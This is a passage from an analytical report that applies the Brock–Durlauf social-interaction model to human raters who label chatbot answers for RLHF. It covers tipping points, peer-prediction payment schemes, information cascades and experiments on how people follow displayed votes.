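One change happens when βJ passes 1 and people have no private preference. Below 1, attendance is 50%. Above 1, that equilibrium becomes unstable and two stable ones branch off from it, at roughly m = ±√(3(βJ − 1)), where m is the average choice on a scale from −1 to 1. The stable shares are about 59% and 41% when βJ is 1.01, and about 75% and 25% when it is 1.1. The gap between them grows quickly but continuously from zero.

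Even a slight private preference removes this threshold for a group that is already on the preferred side. If the private share is 51%, attendance rises smoothly as βJ passes 1, from about 55% when βJ is 0.8 to 63% when it is 0.95 and 78% when it is 1.1. Kochmański and colleagues make the same point about the magnet, where any outside field, however weak, smooths out the transition.

The other transition happens when βJ is already above 1 and the private preference moves past a tipping point. The average then jumps from one stable outcome to the other. Of the two transitions, only this one is abrupt, so showing that imitation grew stronger and passed a threshold is not enough to explain a sudden change in what people choose.

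Weaker imitation can cause a jump if a group is on the side it doesn't privately prefer. In the group with a private share of 55% and an attendance of 10%, suppose J gradually falls, so that βJ drops from 1.5 to about 1.3. Attendance first rises slowly to 26%, then jumps to about 91% when the lower equilibrium disappears. Imitation had kept attendance low, and once it became too weak to do so, people followed their own preferences and others imitated them.

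Below the threshold, change can still be fast. In an evenly split group, imitation multiplies the effect of a small change in private preference by 1/(1 − βJ). *Two-particle correlations and the metal-insulator transition* (2021) derives the corresponding formula for the magnet, in which the response becomes infinite at the threshold. When βJ is 0.8, the multiplier is 5, so a one-point rise in the private share raises attendance by about five points. When βJ is 0.95, a change in the private share from 49% to 51% moves attendance from about 37% to 63%. In weekly figures, this could easily look like a jump. But unlike a true jump, it can settle halfway and is easily reversed. Attendance would stop at 50% if the private share did, and would return to about 37% if the private share went back to 49%.

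### Which outcome a group reaches

When two stable outcomes exist, the equation gives both, and which one occurs depends on what people expect at the start. With a private share of 55% and a βJ of 1.5, as before, the stable outcomes are 10% and 95%, and the unstable equilibrium between them is at about 40%. If employees begin by expecting an attendance of 45%, the share who come in rises to 48%, then 51%, 57% and 65%, and eventually reaches 95%. If they begin by expecting 35%, it falls to 33%, then 31% and 28%, and eventually reaches 10%. A rumour in the first week could therefore leave one company with a nearly full office and another, with identical employees, with a nearly empty one. This is part of the model's appeal to economists. The working-paper version of Brock and Durlauf's article, *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, lists large differences between groups in yes-or-no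 choices among the facts the model can help explain.

Chance can also determine which option a group settles on. In *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions*, Holehouse and Pollitt (2021) calculate how the probabilities of different outcomes change over time in a finite group whose members reconsider their choices at random moments. In one example, a group of 50 people has a private share of 55% and a very high βJ of 5, and starts out evenly divided. The group soon becomes almost unanimous, but it settles on the privately preferred option only slightly more often than on the other, because a few early switches in either direction are enough to bring the rest along.

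In principle, a finite group eventually leaves whichever state it is in, when enough people happen to switch at the same time to carry it past the unstable point. In the very long run, Holehouse and Pollitt's group would spend almost all its time on the preferred side. But the wait is so long that the probabilities after 10 units of time, in which each person reconsiders about 10 times, are indistinguishable from those after 10 billion units.

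With weaker imitation, the wait can be much shorter. Holehouse and Pollitt's other main example has 50 people, a βJ of 1.5 and a private share of about 51%. It takes about 1,289 units of time for the group's starting point to stop mattering. If each person reconsidered once per working day, that would be around five years. The time grows exponentially with the number of people, and with these values, doubling the group to 100 would make it roughly a hundred times longer. Bouchaud points out that Brock and Durlauf don't discuss this, and concludes that a large population has no chance of leaving the worse outcome on its own. A handful of people would switch back and forth so often that calling either outcome stable would be misleading.

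Bouchaud suggests several ways a group can leave the worse outcome before private preferences pass the tipping point. People can coordinate their moves, for example in response to a campaign. Their choices can become noisier, which means a lower β. They can also interact in smaller groups, where a chance majority forms more easily. If people respond mainly to those near them, a subsidy or rule in one place can establish the new behaviour there, and imitation can then spread it. In the office example, management might require one department to come in and leave the others to follow.

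Holehouse and Pollitt also model people who care about everyone's utility as much as their own. These people consider how their choice raises the utility of those who agree with them, so they behave as if J were twice as large. The threshold for βJ falls to 0.5, and the group is more likely to get stuck on the worse option.

### How much depends on the details

The logistic distribution simplifies the algebra, but the jumps don't depend on it. Gordon and colleagues study people whose private preferences differ but stay fixed over time. They show that any smooth distribution of preferences with a single peak produces two stable outcomes if social influence is strong enough relative to the spread of preferences. The threshold is about 2.2 standard deviations of private preferences for a logistic distribution and about 2.5 for a normal one, where social influence is measured as what an option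 gains when the share choosing it goes from 0% to 100%. Jumps therefore require stronger social influence in groups with more varied preferences.

In a very large group, fixed differences between people can produce the same averages as the random variation in Brock and Durlauf's model, but individuals behave differently. For example, if attendance is stable at 93%, the same 7% stay at home every day when preferences are fixed, while a different 7% stay at home each day when the variation is random. Gordon and colleagues warn that the two versions match only under certain conditions, including an infinite population.

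Who responds to whom matters more. The model assumes that everyone reacts to the average of the whole group, which physicists call a mean-field assumption. Bouchaud considers this realistic when the average is public, as with a book's sales figures or an opinion poll. But a version with fixed preferences has no jumps or hysteresis, however strong the imitation, when each person responds only to two neighbours in a line or to three in a branching network. So measuring βJ in people who see the whole group's average would not show that people who hear from only two or three colleagues can shift suddenly as a group.

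Sharing an equation with the physics of magnets also supports the model less than it might seem to. Ostasiewicz and colleagues caution against taking the analogy with phase transitions too far. A magnet's temperature, which corresponds to 1/β, has a meaning grounded in a law of nature and can be measured independently, while "social temperature" has no such basis. The mathematics shows what follows if people respond to an expected average in this way, but we need evidence about people to know whether they do and how strongly.

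## What carries over from the model to raters

The Bradley–Terry and Brock–Durlauf models both give a person's chance of choosing one of two options, so they are easy to combine. Let Δ be the score difference between answers A and B, which settles the odds for a rater who ignores everyone else. Let p be the share of raters who choose A, as the rater estimates it. In Brock and Durlauf's model, the log-odds of choosing A are 2βh + 2βJmᵉ. The first term is the score difference Δ, and the expected average choice mᵉ equals 2p − 1, so

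log-odds of choosing A = Δ + 4βJ(p − ½).

A rater who expects an even split follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose that two answers are equally good, that βJ is 0.5, and that a rater believes 70% of colleagues choose A. The log-odds of choosing A are 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the rater chooses A about 60% of the time. A developer would see the same labels if nobody imitated anyone and A's score were 0.4 higher than B's.

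This formula and the calculations based on it are derivations, not findings. They show how raters would behave if the model described them.

### The response-slope test

Suppose the answers are evenly matched and raters believe that slightly more than half of them, a share of ½ + x, choose A. By the joined formula, the actual share is then about ½ + βJx, so the response slope is βJ. The model's threshold for this slope is 1. With evenly matched answers, a group of similar raters can therefore have several stable outcomes only if a rise of one percentage point in the share they believe chooses A makes them more than one percentage point more likely to choose it.

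Comparing only extreme shares can hide a slope above 1. With βJ at 1.2, raising the believed share from 10% to 90% raises the chance of choosing A from about 13% to 87%. The average slope is therefore 0.93 (74 points divided by 80), even though the slope at a believed share of 50% is 1.2 and the group has two stable outcomes. A safer estimate is the change in log-odds divided by four times the change in the believed share, which gives 1.2 here.

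The test also assumes that raters' beliefs about the share choosing a label change as much as the actual share does. Raters who rely on hints in a chat room might notice only six points of a ten-point rise. A slope of 1.5 with respect to beliefs is then only 0.9 with respect to the actual share, which is below 1, so a small lead dies out.

### Conventions, single pairs and small panels

The model fits conventions better than single pairs, because most pairs get only one label. Option A is then a kind of answer, such as the cautious one, and p is the share of colleagues who would choose the cautious answer in similar cases. The score difference varies from pair to pair, but p carries over.

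When several raters do judge the same pair, imitation links their votes without producing a phase transition. Suppose three raters vote in turn on evenly matched answers, and each takes the votes so far as the group's share. With βJ at 1.5, the second rater agrees with the first about 95% of the time, and the third joins them equally often. The panel is unanimous in about 91% of cases, compared with 25% if its members vote independently. But nothing special happens to the panel when βJ passes 1:

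| βJ | Unanimous panels of three | Stable share choosing A in a very large group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 78% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 84% | 17% or 83% |
| 1.5 | 91% | 7% or 93% |

A developer who finds many unanimous panels therefore can't conclude that the whole workforce could tip. But the panels still add little information. If 60% of raters privately prefer A, the majority of three independent raters chooses A about 65% of the time. With βJ at 1.5, the majority of three raters voting in turn chooses A about 61% of the time, so the developer pays for three labels but gets little more information than one label would provide.

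### Groups in which raters differ

The threshold of 1 applies if everyone responds to everyone else. If only a fraction q of raters do so and the rest judge alone, a one-point rise in the overall share leads to a further rise of qβJ points, and the threshold becomes qβJ = 1. With βJ at 1.5, more than two-thirds of raters must respond before a second stable outcome can exist. Even when 80% respond, the stable shares are about 24% and 76%, because the others remain evenly divided.

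This dilution disappears if the raters who respond to their peers follow only each other, as the regulars in a chat room might. The threshold within that group is still 1, and the aggregate label moves in proportion to the group's share of the data. About 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of Anthropic's early data. If a convention had spread among them from 50% to 93%, the aggregate label would have moved by about 34 points, although a group that small could also switch back by chance.

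Differences in private preference also raise the threshold, because raters with firm views respond less to their peers. Suppose half the raters have a βh of +0.5 and half have −0.5, so one half privately chooses caution 73% of the time and the other 27%. The response slope at an even split falls to about 0.79 × βJ, which raises the threshold for βJ to about 1.27. The same calculation applies if the raters are alike but the pairs differ, half favouring caution and half not.

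A sharply divided group can tip even if the slope at an even split is below 1. Suppose βh is +1 for half the raters and −1 for the other half, so that they privately choose caution 88% and 12% of the time. If βJ is 2.2, the slope at an even split is only about 0.92, so a small lead dies out. But if a campaign pushed the share choosing caution past about 64%, it would keep rising to about 92% and stay there. The even split and the lopsided outcomes in either direction are stable. Gordon and colleagues extend their analysis to such populations, in which preferences have more than one peak. An experiment on divided raters would need to measure the slope at several believed shares.

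### Clear differences in quality

When one answer is plainly better, a second stable outcome exists only if imitation is strong. By the tipping-point formula, βJ must exceed about 1.5 if 60% of raters privately prefer the same answer, 1.8 if 70% do, 2.2 if 80% do and 2.75 if 90% do. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other as often as independent raters would if each had an 84% chance of choosing the more popular answer. If every pair of answers had that split, the answer that fewer raters privately prefer could hold a stable majority only with βJ above about 2.4. Sudden jumps are therefore most plausible for close calls, such as how much caution or detail an answer needs.

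Careless raters would weaken this protection. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) modifies the Bradley–Terry model by multiplying the score difference by the rater's commitment, which ranges from 0 for random labeling to 1 for full commitment. The modified model doesn't include social influence. But suppose that inattention makes raters less sensitive to quality and no less influenced by colleagues, which is plausible if guessing the usual answer takes less effort than reading two long ones. With a score difference of 2, a second stable outcome normally requires a βJ of about 2.6. At a commitment of 0.2, the difference counts as only 0.4, and a βJ of about 1.5 is enough.

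### Local contacts, turnover and time

Raters who hear from only a few colleagues may not respond to the group average. Holehouse and Pollitt consider the average a reasonable simplification when each person has many contacts, but a poor one when a few close ties matter most, as with religion in a family. Bouchaud's examples show that imitation can fail to produce sudden shifts when people have only two or three contacts.

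Several equilibria are still possible when influence is local. Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011), in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, fitted extended versions of the Brock–Durlauf model to data on smoking among American teenagers in 1994–95. In these versions, students respond both to the whole school and to their own friends. At the estimated strengths of these influences, 40 of 41 schools had more than one equilibrium. This result is inferred from the fitted model, and the study did not observe schools jumping between equilibria. The model also leaves out the possibility that smokers choose other smokers as friends, which can look like influence.

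Turnover has an effect similar to partial exposure. If raters stay for eight weeks and take two to learn the local convention, about a quarter of the team judges independently at any time, and the threshold rises to about 1.33. But if newcomers learn the convention during training, it could persist after everyone who started it has left.

A project may also end before its raters reach a stable split. With βJ at 1.5 and evenly matched answers, a 51% share for one answer eventually grows to 93%. But if raters update their beliefs once per weekly batch, the share is only about 61% after six updates and 85% after ten. Over the roughly six weeks that Lambert describes as typical, this would look like slow drift. If raters exchanged views more quickly in a chat room, the same change could happen within a few days.

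### Imitation among raters who see no labels

Payment alone can make raters conform even if they never see each other's labels, because the model depends on what they expect others to choose. Suppose a rater earns a bonus b when a label matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. The expected bonus is bp for choosing A and b(1 − p) for choosing B. The difference, b(2p − 1), equals the social part of the model with J = b/2 if we measure utility in money. Paying b for matching the majority of three colleagues instead makes the incentive to conform 1.5 times as large near an even split, because each one-point rise in p there makes a majority for A 1.5 points more likely.

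Blind raters also can't correct a false belief about their colleagues' choices. Suppose raters are evenly divided, but a rumour convinces them all that 90% of their colleagues choose cautious answers. With βJ at 0.8, about 78% then choose caution. If raters could see that share, they would lower their estimates to 78%, about 71% would choose caution next, and the majority would gradually disappear. Because they can't see it, the share could stay at 78% for as long as they believe the rumour. Hiding labels can therefore preserve a lopsided result even when imitation is too weak to produce several equilibria, and a new rumour could change that result abruptly.

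The wish to keep a job can encourage raters to agree, just as a bonus can. In *Crowd & Prejudice*, Della Penna and Reid (2012) analyse methods that identify good labellers by their agreement with others. Their example is a group of teaching assistants who grade the same exams separately. If they expect rewards for agreement and believe that the others favour neat handwriting, they have a reason to favour it too, even if they know the subject. It is an equilibrium for everyone to follow this shared prejudice. Prejudice and honest agreement can produce the same pattern of grades, so an employer who sees only the grades can't reliably tell them apart. Chatbot raters might favour longer answers for the same reason.

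Della Penna and Reid show that enough trusted answers rule out this equilibrium, because labellers who follow the prejudice will contradict some of those answers. For preference labels, the trusted answers usually come from the developer's own staff. Raters then have a reason to match the staff instead of each other, so their agreement comes from a common cause rather than imitation.

### Paying raters to be honest

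Peer prediction research tries to design payments for agreement that reward honesty. It relies on a person's own judgement being a clue to what others think. A rater who finds A better should become more confident that colleagues do too, so if everyone else reports honestly, honesty can be the best-paid choice. But everyone giving the same answer regardless of what they think can also be an equilibrium.

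In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested how people respond to such payments. Players on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk imagined being children collecting sweets from one of two kinds of house. M&Ms made up 20% of the sweets at one kind and 70% at the other. Each player privately received a sweet from the same unknown house and reported its type, truthfully or not. A player who received M&Ms could work out that the chance of another player having them was 59%, up from 45% before seeing their own sweet.

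In one version, three players earned $1.50 for matching reports of M&Ms, $1.20 for matching reports of gummy bears and much less for a mismatch. Honest reporting would have earned them $0.91 on average. Players saw a summary of earlier reports but couldn't talk. Over 20 rounds, the share of games in which everyone always reported M&Ms rose from 8% to about 46%. Only about 5% of games ended with everyone honest.

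Another version used the agreement bonus described above, paying $1.50 for any match and $0.10 for a mismatch. About 36% of games ended with everyone reporting gummy bears. Gummy bears made up only 55% of the sweets, but nearly all the players who switched from honest reporting to a fixed answer chose them. As in the Brock–Durlauf model, a small initial lean was enough to determine which answer a group settled on.

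Gao and colleagues then changed the payments in four-player games so that unanimous reports were either no longer an equilibrium or paid very little. Players mostly stopped coordinating on one answer, but no game ended with everyone honest. About two-thirds of players who earned a flat $0.90 per round were honest throughout. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) concludes that peer prediction made reports less truthful. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payments, because players on flat pay also played alone and saw nobody else's reports. Honesty also took no effort in these games, whereas a rater has to read two answers to form an honest opinion.

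The result may not hold for every task or scheme. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites a study in which uninformative equilibria did not appear to be a problem, and describes newer schemes designed to make them unattractive. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents one for pairwise comparisons, including those in RLHF. Suppose that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. If people's preferences are reasonably consistent, others are more likely to prefer a third answer, C, to B than to A. The scheme asks one colleague to compare C with B and another to compare C with A. The rater gains for matching the first colleague's report and loses for matching the second's. If everyone always picks the answer listed first, the gain and the loss cancel out. Among equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy, honest reporting pays the most, tied with one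 in which everyone reverses their answers.

That guarantee covers raters who base their reports on their own comparison of the answers, but not those who follow some other visible feature. If every rater picks the longer answer, the reports are perfectly consistent. With a match worth 1 and a mismatch −1, these raters earn 2/3 on average when length is unrelated to quality. This is the highest average the scheme can pay when the three answers are alike in advance, and honest raters earn less because their judgements are noisy. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* mentions the general problem that people may earn more by coordinating on an unintended signal. So a bonus scheme can remove the incentive to give one fixed answer and still reward a shared convention.

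Most schemes give honest raters the highest average score, which is enough to encourage honesty if each extra point is worth the same to the rater. But a rater who loses the job below a certain score cares mainly about staying above it, and might prefer a safer strategy with a lower average. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) proposes a stronger standard, under which honesty gives at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching any given score. Zhang, Pennock and Xu found that no existing scheme met this standard without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for yes-or-no judgements.

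All this would matter most if developers paid raters for agreeing with each other, and there is little sign that they commonly do. Liu, Cai and colleagues describe a system that relies on trust or on laborious checks by experts. They propose a bonus tied to "golden questions", which look like ordinary tasks but have nearly certain answers. *How Humans Help LLMs*, by Liu and colleagues, proposes checking whether each rater is self-consistent. Neither method directly rewards raters for agreeing with each other.

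Golden questions would detect careless raters more easily than imitators. Take a rater with a βJ of 0.5 who believes that only 20% of colleagues will choose A. On a golden question where the rater would otherwise choose A 95% of the time, this belief lowers the chance to about 91%. On an evenly matched pair, it lowers the chance from 50% to about 35%. The rater would pass most golden questions and still be swayed by colleagues on evenly matched pairs, where imitation has the largest effect.

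### Information cascades as a rival explanation

People may copy others to be right rather than to fit in. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the best-known theory of this kind, which concerns information cascades. In the simplest version, people take turns choosing between two options. Each person has a private clue that is right more than half the time, and sees what earlier people chose but not their clues. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own clue.

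Suppose raters are checking which of two answers is factually correct. If the first two choose A, the third can infer that both their clues favoured A. Even if the third rater's own clue favours B, the evidence is two to one, so the sensible choice is A. Later raters learn nothing about the third rater's clue from that choice, so the fourth rater and everyone after are in the same position. When clues are very weak, fewer than four people on average act on their own clue before such a cascade starts.

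Each rater behaves sensibly, but the group wastes most of its information. If each rater's own clue is right 60% of the time, the cascade settles on the correct answer about 69% of the time, however many raters follow. A majority vote of 101 independent raters would be right about 98% of the time.

Cascades and conformity can both make a group depend on its first few choices, so finding that early votes matter doesn't distinguish them. They differ more clearly in how the group responds to new evidence. A cascade rests on little information, and everyone in it knows this, so one public clue as good as a single private one can lead the next rater to follow their own judgement again. In the Brock–Durlauf model with βJ at 1.5, a hint that moves the private share from 50% to 41% only lowers a majority from 93% to 85%. Bikhchandani and colleagues also note that pressure to conform tends to stabilise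 behaviour, whereas cascades are fragile. To help tell the two apart, a developer could publish one well-explained ruling on a disputed kind of pair and see whether the convention collapses.

The size of the crowd should also matter to a rater who wants to be right. If raters know that earlier votes were independent, 600 votes out of 1,000 are far better evidence than 6 out of 10, but both enter the joined formula as a share of 60%.

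Conformity can also occur where cascades can't. Raters who can't see earlier choices can't learn from them, but they can still guess what colleagues would choose. If a question is purely about the rater's own taste, other people's choices contain no useful information, so any copying must have another motive.

Changing the form of the label is another way to test whether raters are in a cascade or wish to agree. Cascades arise easily when people have only two options, because their choices don't show how confident they are. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that when people choose on a continuous scale, even a small difference in belief usually changes the choice, so later people can learn from it. Asking raters how much better one answer is should therefore weaken cascades, though they can still form at the ends of the scale, but it would not remove a rater's wish to agree.

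Rewards can produce either kind of copying. In *Information Cascades* (2001), Hung and Plott had people with private clues announce their decisions in turn under three payment rules. Cascades appeared when people earned money for being right themselves, and also when they earned more for matching the majority than for being right. They were much rarer when the reward depended on whether the majority was right, which gave people a reason to reveal their own clues. A developer who wants independent evidence from raters who can see each other's labels might therefore reward the group's accuracy.

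A rater's motive for imitating also affects how to interpret a measured response slope. A rater who wants to be right should give colleagues' choices less weight after learning that they copied each other, but a rater who wants to fit in has no reason to. An experiment in which people see votes they believe are independent may therefore find a slope above 1 that would fall once they realised others were imitating too.

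## Experiments on how strongly people follow displayed judgements

The best test of the model would be to show raters different vote shares for the same pair of chatbot answers and measure how their choices change. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. But researchers have shown people other people's judgements in several similar settings, and some of the results allow a rough estimate of the response slope. The slopes in this section were calculated for this report from the published figures. Most are below 1, and a group can have several stable outcomes only if the slope is above 1.

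### Choosing the better of two answers

*Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) used the task most like a rater's. Workers on Mechanical Turk read questions and answers from a Stack Exchange forum about learning English and chose the most correct answer. In one condition, 270 workers saw the answers in random order without scores. In the other, 228 workers saw a score beside each answer, with the highest-scored answer on top. The researchers told them that each score was the number of people who had chosen that answer before, but the scores were random numbers.

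When there were two answers, workers chose the top one 58% of the time if they saw scores and less than half the time if they saw none. Both scores were drawn at random from 0 to 100, so the top answer had about 69% of the displayed votes on average, 19 points more than an even split. The scores raised its share of choices by at least 8 points, so the response slope is at least 8/19, or about 0.4.

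The true figure may be much higher. When no scores were shown, workers favoured the lower answer, and the researchers put the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in a million. If they calculated that probability with an ordinary significance test on the 913 choices in that condition, no more than about 42% of the choices went to the top answer. In that case, showing scores raised the top answer's share by at least 16 points, and the slope was at least 0.84.

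However, workers don't seem to have responded to the size of the lead. Among answers in the same position, those with higher scores were not significantly more popular. An answer that led by 51 votes to 49 may have gained about as much as one that led by 90 to 10, although a test on about 600 choices could miss a moderate difference. Workers may simply have trusted whichever answer was on top.

Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, replaced the scores with a single label. Their questions had numerical answers, such as the number of dots in a picture. Of about 1,800 Mechanical Turk workers, 596 wrote down their own guesses, 586 chose between two randomly generated answers, and 587 made the same kind of choice after being told that the first answer was the most popular. The researchers had in fact picked that answer at random.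 Workers chose the first answer 52% of the time without the label and 59% with it.

The slope depends on how workers understood the label. If they thought everyone had chosen the popular answer, the label raised their estimate of its share by 50 points, so the slope is 7/50, or 0.14. If they thought 75% had chosen it, the slope is 0.28. The slope exceeds 1 only if they thought fewer than 57% had chosen it.

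These averages include pairs in which one answer was clearly better, where imitation has less effect. Burghardt and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to separate the effects of quality and influence. In it, most workers choose the answer closer to their own unstated guess, some choose at random, and others always choose the first answer. For two equally good answers, the model implies that the label raised the first answer's share from about 52% to 60%, so the slope is only slightly higher. The effect was about 10 percentage points for counting dots but only 5 for comparing lengths and areas. Random guessing was also more common for the dots, which suggests that people rely more on others when they have little information of their own.

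### When a small effect is enough

A label that shows only which answer is leading can create two stable outcomes even if people respond weakly to it. Suppose two answers are equally good and one gets the first vote. That answer is then labelled "most popular" and attracts about 60% of later votes, so it usually keeps its lead. If the other answer had received the first vote, it would probably have ended up with about 60% instead.

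The slope test assumes that people's beliefs change gradually as the actual share changes. Here, the display is the same whether the leader's share is 51% or 99%, but it reverses if that share falls to 49%. The response therefore jumps at 50%, where its slope with respect to the actual share is infinite.

Burghardt and colleagues (2020) calculate that the better answer is certain to win eventually only if more than 1/(2(1 − p)) of people's own guesses favour it, where p is the fraction of workers who always pick the first answer, among those who don't choose at random. They estimated p at 0.21 with the label, which puts the threshold at about 63%. Below that level, a worse answer that gets ahead early can stay ahead. In their simulations, this was still happening after 20,000 votes.

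The resulting split is much less extreme than the 93–7 split in the Brock–Durlauf model with βJ at 1.5. But if a developer keeps only the majority label, 60–40 and 40–60 splits give opposite labels. Raters who see only which answer is ahead could therefore produce arbitrary majority labels at levels of imitation that would be harmless if they saw the full count.

### Facts, tastes and the risk of standing out

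The strength of imitation also depends on the question and on what happens to people who disagree. In *Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity* (Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz, 2020), 270 students saw what two other students had chosen, then chose between two paintings or between two answers to a difficult knowledge question. Unlike the scores and labels on Mechanical Turk, the displayed choices were real, and the students knew that the other two had chosen independently.

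The researchers used each student's earlier comparisons to infer what the student would have chosen alone, which avoided asking the same question twice. If a student had preferred painting A to painting C, and C to B, they predicted that the student would choose A over B. They then recorded how often students' choices differed from these predictions.

For students with almost no preference between two paintings, the log-odds of switching were 0.87 higher when both peers had chosen the other painting than when the peers disagreed, and 1.22 lower when neither had. The log-odds therefore rose by 2.09 as the share of peers choosing the other painting went from 0% to 100%. In the formula that joins the Bradley–Terry and Brock–Durlauf models, this change equals 4βJ, so βJ is about 0.52. The same calculation gives 0.99 for knowledge questions. Students had more reason to follow others on these,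 because two people who agree about a fact are more likely to be right.

In other sessions, an evaluator from outside the group looked at all three choices and picked one student, who then lost €10. This raised βJ to about 0.86 for paintings and 1.16 for questions. When the chosen student gained €10 instead, βJ fell to about 0.14 and 0.58. Evaluators tended to punish students whose choices differed from their own and reward those who shared their preferences. Blending in was therefore a safer way to avoid the punishment, but a student could win the reward by standing out. A rater who risks dismissal for unusual labels is more like the students who faced a punishment, and one who competes for a prize is more like those who could win a reward.

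The estimates for knowledge questions are too uncertain to show whether the true values are above or below 1. The published standard errors suggest a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, if the errors in the two coefficients are uncorrelated. The estimates also average over people who behaved differently. When students faced punishment on knowledge questions, about half conformed moderately and the other half adopted the majority's choice almost every time they could.

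Applying these figures to a crowd also assumes that people would respond to the share in a large group as they respond to two peers. If everyone in a large group saw only two randomly chosen members, the slope could not exceed 1, the value it would reach if people always followed two agreeing peers. When a share x of the group chooses A, the chance that both peers chose A is x², and the chance that both chose B is (1 − x)². The difference is 2x − 1. In the sessions without punishment or reward, undecided students followed two agreeing peers on knowledge questions about 87% of the time. At that rate, the chance of choosing A would be ½ + 0.37(2x − 1), which has a slope of 0.74 at every share.

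### Tracing the whole response curve

When people see the choices of only two peers, the share choosing an option can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Researchers who study cultural evolution have varied the share more finely to test whether people follow majorities disproportionately. Under the definition in *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity*, someone who sees 75% of a group doing something is a conformist if their own chance of doing it is above 75%.

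*Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* gives a formula for this. If a share x of people choose A, the chance that a newcomer chooses it is

P(A) = xᶠ / (xᶠ + (1 − x)ᶠ).

When f is 1, people copy in proportion to what they see, and each option's share stays the same on average. When f is 2, an option chosen by 60% of people attracts 69% of newcomers. The slope of this curve at an even split is f, so an f above 1 plays the same role as a βJ above 1. But the curves differ near 0% and 100%, so with f above 1 the more common option eventually takes over completely, whereas in the Brock–Durlauf model random variation always leaves a minority.

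In *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* (2012), Claidière, Bowler and Whiten tested for such a response outside the laboratory. They invited visitors to a zoo exhibit to answer questions on cards, in writing or with a drawing, for a chance to win a small prize. They varied the proportion of written answers on display. Visitors were more likely to write when more of the displayed answers were written, but they did not favour the majority form disproportionately. In a follow-up paper, *Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context* (2014), Claidière and colleagues describe the original effect as strong but linear.

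A linear response can't produce two stable outcomes, because a straight line that stays between 0% and 100% over the whole range of shares has a slope of at most 1. The zoo result therefore counts against sudden jumps in that setting, even though the visitors clearly imitated each other. But choosing whether to write or draw is a matter of style, and people may respond differently when they have to judge which of two things is better.

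Group-level data alone give a less reliable estimate of the slope. *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission* defends S-shaped curves as a sign that individuals copy the majority disproportionately. But Eriksson, Cownden and Strimling (2017) show in *Social learning may lead to population level conformity* that a population can drift towards conformity even when each person learns from one role model at a time and can't see a majority. To learn how strongly raters respond to a majority, researchers would need to vary what individual raters see.

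### Votes on websites

In the largest experiment, described in *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly altered the scores of comments on a working news site similar to Reddit and watched how later users voted. Their sample contained 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Raising a comment's score made later users 32% more likely to give it a positive vote and increased its final score by 25% on average. When the researchers lowered a score, users tended to correct it.

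These figures don't give a response slope, because the 32% is a relative increase and users could vote up, down or not at all. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the effect partly to changed opinions and partly to higher turnout. Raters have to label every pair they receive, so the turnout effect wouldn't apply to them.

The contrast between raised and lowered scores doesn't fit the Brock–Durlauf model well, because imitation in the model is equally strong in both directions. This mismatch matters less for preference labels, because every vote for one answer is also a vote against the other. It matters more for the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, because Reddit users vote on each reply separately.

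Visible votes also affect what people read. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, asked about 1,700 Mechanical Turk workers to recommend science stories from a list of 100. Roughly half could see how many earlier workers had recommended each story. After adjusting for content and position, stories with the highest counts received about twice as many recommendations as those with the lowest. The same kind of comparison showed a threefold difference for content and a fourfold difference for position.

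Part of the effect remained among workers who opened the full text of a story. They recommended it 50% of the time without visible votes and 66% with them. Most stories showed this increase, so it didn't come only from workers choosing better stories to read. These workers were closer to a rater's situation, since a rater is supposed to read both answers whatever others think of them.

Workers who saw votes also spent about 20% less time on the task than workers who saw none. Among workers who opened any stories, those who saw votes opened 2.5 on average, compared with 4.3 for those who didn't. The two groups' votes matched the appeal of the stories about equally well. But RLHF raters who used colleagues' choices to save time might notice fewer unusual errors, and the developer would be paying for less new information.

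Displayed judgements can influence some items more than others. In Otterbacher (2018), *Social Cues, Social Biases*, Mechanical Turk workers described photographs of bartenders, firefighters and police officers. Some saw the same three "popular tags" beside every picture ("smile", "strong" and "clever"), which Otterbacher had invented. Workers who saw no tags showed a clear bias only by race, when describing bartenders. Those who saw the tags also used more subjective language about men than about women when describing bartenders and firefighters. A single value of J can't represent an influence that depends on what is in the picture. Workers may also have taken the tags as a sign of what sort of description the employer wanted, in which case they were partly following an instruction.

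### Reviewers who had already given their scores

Influence may be weaker among people who have already recorded a judgement. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the first person to speak sways a discussion, using 1,544 borderline papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICML 2020. Reviewers had already scored each paper from 1 to 6. The researchers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for 755 papers and the least favourable for the other 789. They later asked the reviewer at the opposite extreme to join in, so that the two groups of discussions would differ mainly in who spoke first.

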